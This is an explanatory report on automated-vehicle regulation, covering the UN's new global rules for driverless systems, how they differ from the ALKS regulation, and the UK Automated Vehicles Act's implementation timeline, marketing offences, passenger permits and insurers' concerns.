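On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted rules for automated driving systems that can operate without a driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN regulation under the 1958 Agreement, which brings mutual recognition, and a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. The UN regulation is No. 185, and GlobalAutoRegs lists its scope as cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. Regulation No. 157 initially covered passenger cars in slow motorway traffic.

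The two regulations also establish safety in different ways. Regulation No. 157 sets many fixed limits for a single use, such as the cut-in formula and the minimum of 10 seconds before an ordinary minimum risk manoeuvre. The new regulation has to cover many uses, from motorway cars to driverless buses, so it relies much more on the manufacturer's own case for safety. As the Department for Transport describes it, the manufacturer must provide:

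- a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk;
- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, including monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use;
- test methods, whether simulation, track or road, that the authority can evaluate.

The general standard is "at least equivalent" to a competent and careful human driver, almost the same as the British minimum.

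Handover times illustrate the difference. The draft of the new regulation set no minimum transition period and left the manufacturer to justify one in its safety case. The Act does not set a minimum either, but the Department has asked whether to introduce one. If it chose a minimum of 10 seconds, a car approved abroad with a 7-second handover would have a valid type approval but could not be authorised in Britain with that setting.

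This approach can accommodate designs that WP.29 did not foresee when it wrote the rules, but it makes approval depend more on how well officials examine the manufacturer's argument. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the new rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

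The Department expected the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027 and plans to assess automated vehicles against it at type approval. In its *Call for Evidence* (2026), the technology trade body techUK asked the government to incorporate the rules into UK law for that purpose. Authorisation would remain a separate step.

### Implementation to December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | The Act receives Royal Assent |
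| 10 June to 1 September 2025 | Call for evidence on the safety principles |
| 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 | Call for evidence on type approval, authorisation, insurance, sanctions and other parts of the framework |
| 15 May 2026 | Rules on permits for automated passenger services come into force |
| 17 June to 9 September 2026 | Consultation on the draft Statement of Safety Principles |
| July 2026 | Ministers lay the marketing regulations before Parliament |
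| 7 January 2027 | Marketing regulations come into force |
| Second half of 2027 | Target for the remaining secondary legislation |

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also gives 2027 as the date for implementing the Act. That leaves little time to spare, because the government still has to consult on the authorisation process and get both Houses to approve the Statement.

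The passenger permits came first. A permit exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus law, but under section 85 a service resembling a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which has six weeks to refuse and must give written reasons if it does. London's first robotaxi service, run by Wayve and Uber, did not use a permit. In September, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that its cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. In October, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) examined what criteria should govern consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility.

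The marketing restrictions will affect private cars sooner. Section 78 makes it an offence to promote an unauthorised vehicle using words or symbols that ministers specify in regulations. Section 79 covers any other marketing likely to confuse people about whether such a vehicle can drive itself. Both offences carry up to two years in prison and can be committed anywhere in the world. Under section 78, a business has a defence if it aimed the advertising only at customers outside Great Britain and took proper precautions.

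Until the Act's repeal of AEVA's list takes effect, a vehicle on that list counts as authorised for these purposes. But the list was still empty in May 2026, and a UN approval, including one for ALKS, is no defence. From 7 January 2027, manufacturers will therefore be unable to use the restricted terms to sell a car in Britain unless the minister has first listed or authorised the model.

### The insurers' demands under the Act

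The Act keeps AEVA's rule that the insurer pays the victim first, but once the Act's change takes effect, the rule will apply when an authorised vehicle crashes while an authorised feature is engaged. Insurers therefore still have a direct interest in which vehicles are authorised. In a notice about the June consultation, the British Insurance Brokers' Association called the Statement a "cornerstone" of the safety framework (BIBA (2026)).

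In 2020, Thatcham Research and the ABI wanted the government to class ALKS as assisted driving or wait for better technology. The Act instead leaves the minister to judge each vehicle or type. Of the four conditions they set in April 2021, the one on road signs is the closest to being met. The self-driving test covers obedience to British traffic law, and the first draft principle mentions signs and temporary restrictions. The insurers also wanted an independent organisation to confirm that cars could read the signs. Government examiners could do this, but the rules on evidence do not exist yet.

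The Act requires only that a car deal safely with an unanswered transition demand. It does not require the car to be able to change lanes to avoid an incident, or to find a safe place to stop at the side of the road. Ministers have not yet decided whether stopping in a live lane can count as safe, which is perhaps the most important question they have left to answer on ALKS. If they decide that it cannot, a car that stops in its lane could satisfy the UN regulation but not qualify as self-driving in Britain.

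Section 14 lets ministers require companies to share information with insurers, and the Department for Transport has given settling claims as an example of when companies might have to do so. The Act does not provide for the neutral server that insurers wanted, so their access to crash data will depend on the regulations and on the conditions attached to each authorisation.
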